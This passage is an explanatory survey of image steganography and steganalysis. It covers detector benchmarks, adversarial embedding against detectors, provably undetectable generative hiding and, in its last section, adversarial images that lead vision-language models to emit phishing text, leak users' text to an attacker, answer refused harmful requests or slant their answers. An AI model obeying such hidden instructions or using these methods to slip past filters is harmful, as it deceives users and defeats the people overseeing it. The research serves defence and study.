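The network detects a payload of 0.3 bits per non-zero AC coefficient about as well as GFR detects one of 0.5. At 0.1, all three detectors are close to guessing. In a JPEG with 50,000 non-zero AC coefficients, that payload would be 625 bytes, which is enough for a short instruction.

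Bernard and colleagues tested detectors against J-UNIWARD at a payload of 0.4 on images of 512 × 512 pixels. The error rates were 16.2% for DCTR, 10.0% for GFR, 7.5% for Xu's network and 6.0% for SRNet. These rates are far lower than those in the table, partly because the images have four times as many pixels, as the square root law predicts. The images also came from a different collection, which may explain some of the difference.

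Even a false-positive rate of 6% would mean about 60,000 wrongly flagged images in every million that a platform receives.

### Three public contests

Researchers could choose test images that suited their own detectors, so in three contests they competed on images whose labels they didn't know. Bas, Filler and Pevný organised the first, BOSS, and describe it in *Break Our Steganographic System* (2011). Participants received several thousand greyscale photographs and the HUGO program, and had to sort 1,000 unlabelled images into covers and stego images carrying 0.4 bits per pixel. A team from Binghamton University won with 80.3% correct answers, using tens of thousands of statistics and an ensemble classifier. *Breaking HUGO* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011) recounts the team's work in chronological order. One difficulty was that some test images came from a camera absent from the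 training set.

The organisers of ALASKA, a contest that ran until early 2019, designed it around this kind of difficulty. According to *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* by Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, it differed from BOSS in using colour JPEGs, several hiding methods and a wide range of image sources. The organisers ranked entries by the share of stego images a detector missed when it wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Binghamton won again, with a final entry that missed about a quarter of the stego images. According to the contest blog (ALASKA, 2019), the team's submission of 10 November beat the previous best by more than ten percentage points, and few rivals improved much afterwards.

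The winning system was a large collection of SRNet networks. According to the lecture slides *Modern Steganalysis*, the team trained a separate set for each JPEG quality level and fed the networks different combinations of brightness and colour channels. The team's talk *Breaking ALASKA* reports that training a network to identify the hiding method, instead of only classifying images as "cover" or "stego", also helped. On small tiles at quality 75, this cut the miss rate at a 5% false-positive rate from 11.4% to 9.6%.

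The team found an easier way to detect hidden messages in JPEGs saved at quality 100. Compression hardly rounds anything at that setting, so when software decompresses a clean file, the pixel values fall closer to whole numbers than expected by chance. Hiding a message moves them further away, and a detector that looks at these rounding errors was right 99.99% of the time. Bernard and colleagues note that 16% of the images uploaded to Flickr have this quality setting.

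ALASKA2 followed in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas wrote in *ALASKA-2* that they wanted to test academic methods on realistic images. Participants got 75,000 colour JPEGs at three quality levels, each as a clean copy and in three stego versions made with different methods. The score was an area under the curve of recall against false positives, with extra weight where false positives are few. A perfect detector would score 1, and the best entry reached about 0.93. Prize-winning entrants had moved from networks built specially for steganalysis to large networks already trained to recognise everyday objects, which they retrained on stego images.

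The conditions behind these scores favoured the detectors in one respect. The organisers supplied labelled training images made with the same hiding methods and much the same processing as the test images, whereas a warden on the open internet has to guess both.

### Cover-source mismatch

A detector learns what clean images from its training source look like, but photographs from another source look different for reasons unrelated to hidden messages. Noise in a camera sensor's raw data is independent from pixel to pixel, and the software that processes the picture makes it correlated. Denoising makes neighbouring residuals move together, while sharpening makes them move in opposite directions. Detectors look for signs of hiding in these same residuals.

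Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, measure the damage with a quantity called regret:

regret = error after training on the wrong source − error after training on the right source

They collected photographs from three Flickr users, each of whom had used one camera model and one compression setting. Detectors trained on a user's own kind of images had error rates of 1% for the Sony and Canon photographs and 3% for the Nikon ones. The researchers then trained detectors on images from a different collection, compressed with the same JPEG table. The regret, or increase in error, was 37 percentage points for Sony, 30 for Nikon and 45 for Canon. On the Canon photographs, the detector was wrong 46% of the time, barely better than guessing.

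This happened under conditions that favoured the warden. He knew the hiding method, and the payload was one bit per non-zero coefficient, two and a half times the 0.4 that most laboratory tests use. Several years of research produced a gap of about ten points between DCTR and SRNet in Bernard's tests. Training on the wrong photographs worsened results by three or four times that much.

Alice can be misled in the same way. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) retested WOW, UNIWARD and two newer methods on further versions of the photographs from the first contest. It warns that hiding methods tuned on one standard collection may be over-optimised for it and do badly on other images. However, Alice usually has the cover and can choose another, whereas the warden must judge whatever image arrives.

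### Hiding and detecting as a game

Alice can use a trained detector, unlike a statistical test, to work out how to change a picture so that it looks more innocent. The calculation that trains a network also produces a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each coefficient would push the verdict towards "cover". Tang and colleagues used this in a method called adversarial embedding. Where the gradient favours a step up, their program gives that step a lower penalty and the step down a higher one. The usual code then hides the message, so Bob extracts it as before, and most changes to the coefficients with adjusted penalties go in the direction that deceives the detector.

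At a payload of 0.4 bits per coefficient, the target network missed 99.6% of the images made with adversarial embedding. It also wrongly flagged 17.5% of clean images, for a total error of 58.5%, which is worse than chance. When the warden retrained the network on examples of the new images, its error fell to 25.8%, still higher than the 18.7% for plain J-UNIWARD. Adversarial embedding let Alice hide about 0.1 bits more per coefficient at the same risk of detection.

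Tang's program adjusts only as many coefficients as it needs to get past a known detector. Adjusting more backfires because it leaves traces that a retrained detector can find. In a variant where half of all coefficients were always adjustable, the old detector did about as badly as against the original program, with 56.9% errors, but the retrained detector made only 18.7% errors, so Alice gained nothing.

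Tang and colleagues then let both sides take turns for five rounds. In each round, Alice attacked the latest detector, and the warden retrained it on her new images. The detector's error was between 58% and 62% before retraining and between 23% and 26% afterwards, falling slightly to 23.2% by the fifth round. Neither side gained a lasting lead, and the advantage in each round went to whichever side had last adapted to the other.

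On a platform, the attacker usually moves last, because the detector is already in place when the image arrives. A warden with an archive can retrain the detector and rescan old images, which helps an investigator but comes too late if a program or an AI model has already acted on the message. But the attacker's advantage depends on knowing the detector. The GFR detector's error rose only from 30.4% to 35.3% on Tang's images, which were not designed to fool it and were not in its training data.

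The two sides could take turns adapting forever, so game theorists look for a stable point where neither can do better by changing its strategy. There are far too many possible strategies to list. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) explains that Alice can instead simulate the contest on her own computer, playing both roles before she sends anything. Wardens can use the same approach, and *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) analyses the stable point to make detection more reliable.

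Solène Bernard, Patrick Bas, John Klein and Tomáš Pevný turned Alice's simulation into a procedure with a min-max rule. Alice keeps every detector she has trained so far, and for each picture she chooses the stego version z that does best against the detector most dangerous to it:

z* = argmin over z of ( max over f of f(z) )

Here f(z) is the probability that detector f assigns to "stego". Suppose one version scores 0.1 with the newest detector but 0.9 with an old one, and another scores 0.40 and 0.45. The rule picks the second because its highest score is lower. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* reports that the error of Xu's network on J-UNIWARD images rose from 7.1% to 20.7% after eight rounds at quality 75, and from 23.4% to 49.2% after only three rounds at quality 95.

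Bernard and colleagues found a weakness in the method Tang used to make the images for these first results. The method attacks one detector at a time, so each new batch of images got past the newest detector, but earlier ones still caught it. Bernard and colleagues' program, Backpack, adjusts the costs of all coefficients step by step until the image gets past every detector so far. Real changes come in whole steps and have no useful gradient, so Backpack starts with smooth, fractional changes and gradually sharpens them into whole ones. The following errors are for a payload of 0.4 at quality 75, and the warden trained afresh on the final images in each case. Alice had used only Xu's network in her simulation.

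| Hiding method | Xu's network | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD | 7.5% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| Min-max with Tang's method, seven rounds | 22.0% | 10.7% | 26.7% | 25.8% |
| Min-max with Backpack, seven rounds | 47.6% | 15.6% | 32.9% | 31.5% |

Here the warden moves last and still does little better than guessing with Xu's network, whereas in Tang's result retraining always restored most of the detection. But SRNet, which Alice had not simulated, has an error rate of only 15.6%. The stable point therefore protects her against the kinds of detector she simulated but not necessarily others, much as OutGuess evaded the histogram tests but was detected with another statistic.

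Alice can add more detectors to her simulation, as Bernard and colleagues did with SRNet and a third network, EfficientNet, but this requires more computation. By the third round, optimising a single image took an average of 16 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. From the fourth round on, the processor could no longer hold all the detectors at once, and the researchers had to drop the older ones. An attacker can easily do this much computation for one image, but may not be able to do it for thousands of different images.

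### Unseen sources and methods in 2025 and 2026

Detectors can still do well against new hiding methods if they have examples to learn from. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, Mallet (2026) examined neural networks that hide one picture inside another of the same size. A standard classifier using rich-model statistics from 2012 detected the resulting images with over 99% accuracy. Mallet's own detector, which uses only eight numbers per image, reached up to 84.6%. But these methods hide very large payloads, and the classifier was trained on stego images, so the result is weak evidence that a warden could detect a small message hidden by an unfamiliar method.

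*H.265/HEVC Video Steganalysis Based on CU Block Structure Gradients and IPM Mapping* (2026) trained detectors on high-resolution videos made with two hiding methods and tested them on low-resolution videos made with two others. The rival detectors' accuracy varied widely with payload and compression, and was worst at low payloads. The paper's own detector was steadier, and its accuracy generally rose with the payload.

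For images, Abecidan and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch directly. Their program, TADA, takes 500 unlabelled images from the suspicious source and learns a filter that gives other photographs the same noise patterns. The warden then hides messages in those photographs and trains a detector on them. In a simple test with an artificial denoising filter, this cut the regret from 50 points to 2, even though all the suspicious images contained messages.

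On the Flickr photographs, the regret fell to 7–9 points for Sony and 6–9 for Nikon, but only to 24–27 for Canon. Results from older remedies varied more across the three camera makes. Training on a mixture of eight sources left a regret of 14 points for Sony, 7 for Nikon and 36 for Canon. Assigning each image to the most similar of the eight sources eliminated the regret for Nikon but left 27 points for Sony and 35 for Canon.

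TADA also requires the analyst to know the hiding method, and all 500 images must have gone through the same processing. An investigator who has seized one suspect's photo collection could meet the second condition, but a platform that receives single images from thousands of strangers could not.

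## Generated images and the theory of undetectable hiding

The hiding methods described so far all change an existing photograph by rules that people designed. From 2017 on, researchers trained neural networks to hide and read the messages. Others used the secret message to steer an image generator instead of changing a photograph, and for some of these schemes they can prove that no detector does better than guessing.

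### Networks that hide and networks that read

Shumeet Baluja's networks of 2017 hid one colour picture inside another of the same size. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, hid strings of bits instead, and trained four parts together. An encoder takes a cover image and a message and produces the stego image. A noise layer damages that image as a real channel might, by cropping, blurring or compressing it. A decoder tries to read the message from what is left, and a critic guesses whether an image is clean. Training the encoder and decoder lowers the sum

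L = L_message + λ₁ · L_image + λ₂ · L_critic

L_message is the average squared difference between the bits sent and the bits decoded, and L_image is the same measure for the pixels of the cover and stego images. L_critic falls when the critic classifies stego images as clean. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three losses. The critic also keeps training, so the encoder has to keep removing the traces the critic learns to detect.

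JPEG compression was hard to train against because its rounding step has no useful gradient. Zhu and colleagues instead trained with imitations of it, one of which keeps only 25 of the 64 brightness coefficients in each block and 9 in each colour channel. After real JPEG compression, a decoder trained without any noise got 50% of the bits right, the same as guessing, while one trained on the imitation got 85%. That is still too few for a usable message, since the researchers estimate that an error-correcting code that takes up half the capacity recovers everything when 95% of the bits are correct but fails more than nine times in ten at 90%.

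Zhang, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019), in *SteganoGAN*, left out the noise layer and aimed for capacity. At the highest setting their encoder tries to put six bits into every pixel, and on a collection of everyday scenes the decoder got 87% of them right. The code they assume needs two bits of redundancy for every wrong bit, so with an error rate p of 0.13 the usable payload is

(1 − 2p) · 6 = 0.74 · 6 ≈ 4.4 bits per pixel

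Full LSB replacement manages three bits in a colour pixel, and adaptive methods usually hide about 0.4.

### How detectors did against them

Zhu and colleagues tested secrecy without the noise layer, at 0.2 bits per pixel, using a detector that made its own training examples with the hiding program. The detector was right 98% of the time when it used the network that had produced the images, but 50% of the time when it used five other copies trained identically from different random starting points. The same detector was right 70% of the time against HUGO and 68% against WOW. Zhu and colleagues inferred that each trained copy hides messages in its own way, so the network's weights would protect Alice much as a key does.

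SteganoGAN's best-known result overstates how hard its images are to detect. StegExpose, a free detection tool, reached an area under the curve of only 0.59 on them, where 0.5 is guessing. But StegExpose combines the chi-square test, RS analysis and two similar methods, all built to catch LSB replacement, which SteganoGAN doesn't use. When Zhang and colleagues tested a neural detector trained on images from other copies of SteganoGAN, they had to hide at most 2 bits per pixel to keep the area under the curve to no more than 0.8.

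Sun and colleagues retested both methods in 2026 with harmful instructions as payloads. They give detection results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect detector. These are the figures for photographs from the ALASKA2 contest:

| Hiding method | Rich-model classifier | SRNet | SiaStegNet | Instructions recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0% |
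| SteganoGAN | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 79% |

SiaStegNet, another neural detector, took half an hour to train and needs 1.4 milliseconds per image. Here the warden had examples from the same trained copy that made the test images, as when Zhu's detector scored 98%. Without matching examples, the detectors failed. SiaStegNet trained on HiDDeN images scored 0.00 on SteganoGAN images, calling practically all of them clean. HiDDeN also failed as a carrier, because small bit errors ruined all the long texts.

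Results for picture-in-picture hiding vary just as much. According to *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021), SRNet detected images made with Baluja's method with 99.58% accuracy, but those made with HiNet, a later network, with only 55.86%. Sun and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.98 for SRNet against HiNet. But their copy of HiNet distorted the cover images much more than other researchers' copies, with a PSNR of about 35 dB compared with 46 dB, so both results may be right for the copy each group tested.

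Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, tested whether a hiding network's weights can serve as a key. They trained one copy of HiNet in the usual way and applied its decoder to stego images from ten other networks. The output was murky but often recognisable. To measure this, they had a vision model match each extracted picture to its original among all the hidden pictures in the test. The model ranked the original first in 65% of cases for the network that leaked most and in under 1% for the two that leaked least. A change to the training raised one of those two to 14%. Most of the networks had independently learned to hide in fine texture, which probably helps one network's decoder extract pictures hidden by another. The attack exposes pictures, which remain recognisable when half-decoded, but a text payload would need nearly every bit. Even so, a warden who trains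 his own copy of a public method can recover much more than he could with a wrong cryptographic key.

### Letting the message choose the sample

All these methods have to imitate photographs whose distribution nobody knows. A sender who uses a generator has an advantage, because the generator computes the probabilities of its own outputs.

Suppose that a program draws a picture pixel by pixel, and at some point in the sky it finds four shades equally likely. Normally a random number picks one. Alice wants to send the bits 10, so she could simply use the third shade. But messages have patterns, and if hers often began with 10, the third shade would turn up too often. She therefore encrypts first, by adding two secret key bits without carrying (the XOR operation):

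| Key | Encrypted bits (10 XOR key) | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | third |
| 01 | 11 | fourth |
| 10 | 00 | first |
| 11 | 01 | second |

The key is random, so each shade still appears a quarter of the time, whatever the message. Bob sees the fourth shade, reads 11, applies the key 01 and gets 10. Cachin's divergence between stego and ordinary pictures is

D = 4 · ¼ · log(¼ / ¼) = 0

and a detector that flags 5% of ordinary pictures from this program must miss 95% of the stego ones. The square root law doesn't apply here, because Alice knows the distribution exactly.

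In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that secure steganography exists if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern encryption also depends on them. In their general method, Alice doesn't need to know the probability of any cover. She draws ordinary covers until a keyed function of one yields the bit she wants, then sends that one. A warden with realistic computing time cannot distinguish her choice from an ordinary cover without breaking the cryptography. The method is wasteful, since one bit takes two draws on average and ten bits in a single cover would take about a thousand.

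### Perfect security through couplings

Cachin's stricter standard, D = 0, holds against wardens with unlimited computing power. Wang and Moulin showed in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a scheme can meet this standard with a payload that grows in proportion to the cover, if the cover consists of independent samples. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended this result to sources with limited memory and proved that some assumption about the source is necessary.

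Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, removed the restriction to particular sources. They proved that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if it follows a coupling, which is a table of how often each encrypted message occurs together with each output. The table's row and column totals must match the original distributions of encrypted messages and outputs.

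Take three outputs, A with probability ½ and B and C with ¼ each, and two encrypted bits. Alice can send A for 00 and 01, B for 10 and C for 11. The totals match, so the warden learns nothing. When Bob receives B or C he knows both bits, and when he receives A he knows the first, which makes 1.5 bits on average. Alice could also ignore the message and pick at random. That table is a coupling too, and just as secure, but it carries nothing. The amount transmitted is

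I = H(bits) + H(output) − H(both together)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The first two terms are fixed, at 2 and 1.5, so the best table is the one with the lowest joint entropy. Here that is 2, against 3.5 for picking at random.

Real probabilities are less tidy. With outputs A, B and C at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a single encrypted bit, Alice can send A in 80% of cases and C in 20% when the bit is 0, and B in 60% and C in 40% when it is 1. Each output keeps its original probability, but if Bob receives C, he knows only that the bit is 1 with probability ⅔. The iMEC algorithm of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tracks this uncertainty and uses later outputs to encode the part of the message about which Bob is least certain. Finding the coupling with the lowest entropy is computationally hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of that minimum.

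The researchers tested iMEC on a language model (GPT-2), a speech generator and a generator of 32 × 32-pixel pictures. The measured divergence was about as small as the computer's rounding error, and many orders of magnitude below that of three earlier methods. The University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* reports a gain in encoding efficiency of up to 40%.

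Some bit errors remain, however, and *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) considers iMEC too slow for a language model's full vocabulary. A rival method, described in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), avoids couplings. In a simple example, three outputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, with A ending at 0.4, B at 0.7 and C at 1, and the key supplies a random number, say 0.3. To send a 0, Alice takes the output at 0.3, which is A. To send a 1, she adds 0.5 and takes the output at 0.8, which is C. A random number shifted by a half (and wrapped around at 1) is still evenly spread, so the probabilities don't change. If A stretched to 0.9, both positions would fall within it and she could send nothing, so a predictable generator leaves little room for a message.

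### Hiding in the noise of a diffusion model

Most image generators today are diffusion models, which start with a grid of random numbers, called noise, and remove the noise step by step to produce a picture. *PRoADS* (2026), a paper on generated audio, distinguishes schemes that hide bits in the finished output, in the intermediate states and in the initial noise. Hiding bits in the initial noise suits a security proof well. The numbers in it follow a bell curve around zero, so each is as likely to be positive as negative. In a simple version, Alice uses encrypted bits to set the signs and leaves the sizes random. The noise keeps exactly its ordinary distribution, and so does the finished picture, because the model computes the picture from the noise in the usual way.

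Bob has to run the process backwards, and the result is only approximate. Stable Diffusion, for example, makes a 512 × 512 picture from 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 starting numbers. Hiding one bit in the sign of each number would give 2,048 bytes. If a tenth of the signs came back wrong, an error-correcting code could carry at most about 53% of that, or roughly 1,090 bytes, which is still several paragraphs of text. *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) points out that Bob usually needs the text prompt too, and that small changes to it can wreck the recovery, so it proposes a model that works without one.

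Sun and colleagues measured a diffusion scheme called CRoSS, which generates its image from a secret picture instead of encrypted bits, so the proofs above do not cover it. The recovered pictures had a PSNR of about 19 dB, a typical error of 27 levels out of 255, and each image took almost 24 seconds. The provably secure schemes of 2026 focus on making extraction more reliable. *PRoADS* and *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* (2026) both do this by optimising in the model's latent space, the compressed representation in which it works.

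### What the proofs assume

The XOR step needs one fresh key bit for every message bit, agreed in advance over a safe channel. Practical schemes instead stretch a short key into a long series of pseudorandom numbers, which gives only the weaker kind of guarantee that Hopper and colleagues gave. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) proves its scheme secure by comparing three versions of it. The first uses the pseudorandom numbers, the second replaces them with truly random ones, and the third leaves out the message. Nobody can tell the last two apart, and a warden who could tell the first two apart would have broken the pseudorandom generator. The proof is sound, but its guarantee holds only if the generator is secure and the key stays secret.

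Exact sampling is the least troublesome condition. If rounding caused a divergence of 10⁻¹⁰ per choice, a million choices would add up to 10⁻⁴, and the warden's two error rates would still sum to at least 0.993. Alice's selection of pictures is a greater risk. If she generates ten and sends the prettiest, or discards those with mangled hands, the pictures she sends no longer follow the distribution in the proof. Bob's computer must also reproduce her probabilities closely, or he will misread the choices.

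Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define security only against passive wardens, who inspect messages without altering them. When a generator works pixel by pixel or word by word, each choice depends on the earlier ones, so a single alteration can cause the receiver to make decoding errors from that point on. *STEAD* (2026) states that none of the earlier provably secure methods for ordinary language models survives any tampering, and proposes one built on a diffusion language model. Images are usually altered in transit. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten stego images, made with a picture-in-picture network, to each of three social media platforms. The payload stayed readable on X and Instagram, but Facebook's compression destroyed it in all ten images. A defender can go further and regenerate the picture, and making a message undetectable does not protect it from that.

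On a real platform, the assumption that matters most is about what counts as an "ordinary" picture. The proofs show that Alice's picture looks like any other output of her generator, but not that it looks like a photograph. When Sun and colleagues tested seven neural detectors on CRoSS images against photographs, the detectors achieved F1 scores between 0.98 and 1.00. This is weak evidence that they detected hidden messages, since they may have learned to recognise generated pictures and would perhaps have flagged an empty one too. Recognising generated pictures would be enough to expose Alice where nobody else posts them, but it is nearly useless where they are common. If 200,000 of a million uploads were innocent generated images and 100 more carried messages, a perfect detector of generated images would flag 200,100, and about one flag in 2,000 would be right. The app itself could also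 give a user away if it were found on their phone, the University of Oxford warned.

### A model that holds no key

The proofs assume an adversary who sees the finished image and may know the algorithm and the generator, but lacks the key. A VLM that receives a stranger's picture is in the same position. In the toy case, the fourth shade means 10 under the key 01 and 00 under the key 11, and both are equally likely. The picture has the same distribution whatever the message, so anything the vision encoder computes from it does too. The VLM is therefore no more likely to follow the hidden instruction than to do the same thing by chance after seeing an ordinary picture from that generator. The guarantee is slightly weaker with a pseudorandom key, but a VLM could beat it only by breaking the cryptography.

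Conversely, a payload that a VLM can read without a key cannot be perfectly hidden. Suppose that a model carries out the attacker's instruction for 60% of the stego images and does the same thing for 1% of clean ones. Watching its behaviour is then itself a detector, with an advantage of 0.59, and Pinsker's inequality gives

D ≥ 2 · 0.59² ≈ 0.70

per image, compared with the 0.02 that served as a modest risk in the earlier examples. This only establishes that a detector exists. To use it, the defender would have to run the same model on the same request in a safe setting and know which behaviour to look for, and an attacker might aim at a model or a request that the defender never tries.

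This protection ends once the system has the key. A user attempting a jailbreak can supply it, and a filter that sees only the picture then provably cannot detect the hidden message. In a prompt injection, the attacker would have to deliver the key to the victim's system by another route, such as a web page or a tool's instructions, where a defender could also read it. With a diffusion scheme, the system would also have to run the generator backwards, which requires the generator's weights and a lot of computation. Attackers have little reason to use such schemes while simpler hiding works. *Odysseus* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) needed only a trained hiding network, with no proof of undetectability, to jailbreak commercial systems.

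## Hidden instructions that vision-language models read directly

An attacker can steer someone else's vision-language model with an instruction hidden in an image, without supplying a key or a decoding program. The model's vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors for the language model, responds to some things that people miss. Researchers have hidden instructions using small computed changes to the pixels, text in nearly the same colour as its background, and images whose text appears only after a service shrinks them.

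### Computing a perturbation that produces a chosen answer

To make an adversarial perturbation, the attacker chooses a text y* that the VLM should produce and searches for a change δ to the picture:

minimise L( f(q, x + δ), y* )  subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

Here x is the original picture, q is the user's question and f is the model. L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y*. The loss is about 13.8 when that probability is one in a million and about 0.1 when it is 90%. The limit ε keeps the picture looking much the same. With ε = 8, a colour value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

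The attacker solves this in small steps, using the same kind of gradient that Tang and colleagues used to get stego images past a detector. Each step moves all the colour values slightly in the direction that makes y* more likely, then pulls back any that have passed the limit. Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, so in practice the attacker needs an openly available model.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, arrived at this method after two simpler ones failed. They first wrote the instruction visibly into the picture, but the two open models they attacked, LLaVA and PandaGPT, did not follow it. They then tried to compute a picture whose vectors matched those of the instruction's words. This failed because the image encoder and the part of the model that processes text were not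 trained to produce similar vectors. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole picture into one vector, the size the language model uses for a single word or part of a word, so there is no room for a sentence.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues perturbed images so that the models answered with text of the attacker's choice, such as a phishing message. In a variant called dialog poisoning, the model's first answer announces that it will follow a certain instruction. The chatbot keeps its answers in the conversation history, so it reads the instruction again with every later question and follows it. The user can see the announcement, so the attack isn't stealthy. The researchers set no limit on the size of the perturbation and gave no success rates, so their examples show only that the attack is possible.

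The choice of victim still matters for defenders. Even a chatbot without internet access can receive strangers' instructions, because its user may save a picture containing them from a website or an email and ask about it, unknowingly delivering the attack.

The same method works on sound, because a recording is also a series of numbers that an attacker can adjust slightly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues blended instructions into audio clips for PandaGPT. One clip made the model output a phishing message when the user asked it to describe the sound, and another made it bring up Italy in its later answers. These were again single examples, reported without success rates. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) is about stealthy audio injections against AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf.

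### How large the change has to be

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured how an attack's success depends on the perturbation limit ε. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. Since an attacker rarely knows what the user will ask, they computed each perturbation to work across a collection of requests, then tested it on new ones.

The attacks had three goals: to make the model output a fixed sentence exactly, send the user's text to the attacker in a correctly formed email command, or comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The collection consisted of 52,000 ordinary instructions for the first two goals and harmful requests for the third. The second column of the table gives the PSNR if every colour value changes by the full amount. For comparison, full LSB hiding has a PSNR of about 51 dB.

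| Largest change per colour value | PSNR at that change | Fixed sentence | Leak of the user's text | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18 dB | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| 16 | 24 dB | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 8 | 30 dB | 99% | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 36 dB | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 42 dB | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 1 | 48 dB | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0 (untouched picture) | – | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Attacks on LLaVA succeed far less often when they can change pixel values by at most two levels instead of four. This is evidence against Pathade's proposal that encoders "inadvertently extract" messages hidden by classical methods. LSB hiding changes values by one level and takes no account of the encoder. If one-level changes fail even when an attacker computes them to steer the model, changes that merely store bits are very unlikely to succeed. LLaVA is only one model, though, and a better search might find perturbations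 that work at two levels.

An attacker may control only part of what the model sees, such as an advertisement on a web page that an agent screenshots. Bailey and colleagues tested this with square patches that the attacker could fill freely. A patch covering 7% of the picture produced the fixed sentence 95% of the time if it always appeared in the same place. When the position varied at random, a patch covering 51% of the picture succeeded 98% of the time, but one with a little over half that area failed completely. An agent's user therefore gets some protection if the attacker can't predict where the advertisement will appear.

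Making a model behave consistently as though it had read a certain text is much harder than making it produce a fixed sentence. Bailey and colleagues tried this with the false statement that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. They recorded how the model answered many questions when its input included the statement, then computed a picture meant to produce the same answers without it. They tested the model on 20 questions that depend on the tower's location, such as which river runs past it. With the written statement, all the answers were consistent with Rome. With a picture that could change without limit, 85% were. The figure fell to 40% when pixel values could change by at most 32 levels, and to 5% at a limit of 8 levels. So the small perturbations that reliably produce a fixed sentence can't yet replace an arbitrary written instruction.

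### Pictures that slant the answer

An attack that makes the model output a fixed sentence works poorly against an attentive user, because the sentence doesn't answer the user's question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, computed perturbations that let the model answer the question but slant its response. In one of their examples, a perturbed chart of a falling share price leads the model to describe the fall as a chance to buy.

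For each of 15 pictures, they had a language model write 100 questions, with answers that were relevant to the picture and had the desired slant. They used 40% of these pairs to compute the perturbation and the rest to test it. The table gives the share of answers that met the attacker's goal for three open models. Each cell lists the results for the untouched picture, the untouched picture with a written instruction, and the perturbed picture without one, in that order.

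| Attacker's goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44% | 13 / 68 / 41% | 11 / 36 / 43% |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33% | 3 / 25 / 5% | 26 / 2 / 18% |
| Answer in Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80% | 0 / 1 / 21% | 0 / 1 / 37% |
| Advertise an investment | 0 / 36 / 51% | 0 / 9 / 33% | 0 / 1 / 49% |
| Include a malicious link | 0 / 11 / 22% | 0 / 9 / 25% | 0 / 1 / 31% |

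The perturbed pictures often worked better than the written instruction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training these models to describe images suppressed abilities that the underlying language models still have, and that the perturbation restores them. However, the comparison also reflects how badly these models follow written instructions, and newer models follow them far better. The attack also sometimes failed. For example, InstructBLIP was less likely to sound negative with the perturbed pictures than with the untouched ones.

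A second language model rated about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the picture, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

It is less clear whether the user would notice something wrong with the picture. These results come from changes of up to 32 levels, and the perturbed pictures had an average SSIM of only about 0.35, where 1 means identical to the original. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary edited copies scored only slightly higher. This is weak evidence that the perturbations are hard to see, because the edits included mirroring and changes of perspective, which greatly lower the score without making a picture look damaged. When they halved the limit to 16 levels, the success rate for a positive tone on MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%.

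### Do the pictures work on closed models?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their main models, so attackers can't compute gradients for them. They can instead compute the perturbation on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one, an effect researchers call transfer.

In early studies, hidden instructions transferred poorly between models. Bailey and colleagues made pictures that caused LLaVA to produce a fixed sentence, but these failed on another open model, BLIP-2, and pictures made for BLIP-2 failed on LLaVA. They then computed one picture for LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, which worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports tests on more than 40 VLMs, in which it was very hard to make a picture that jailbreaks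 many of them. Transfer partly succeeded between models that started out identical and differed only in some later training. The results suggest that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes the encoder's output to the language model.

Zhang and colleagues had more success among open models. Pictures computed on one version of MiniGPT-4 raised the share of negative answers from 5% to 35% on another version and from 26% to 42% on InstructBLIP. On GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, the share of negative answers rose only from 5% to 6%, and the share of positive answers fell from 28% to 23%. They reported only the best of ten versions of each picture, which favours the attack, so the failure on GPT-4o is quite convincing.

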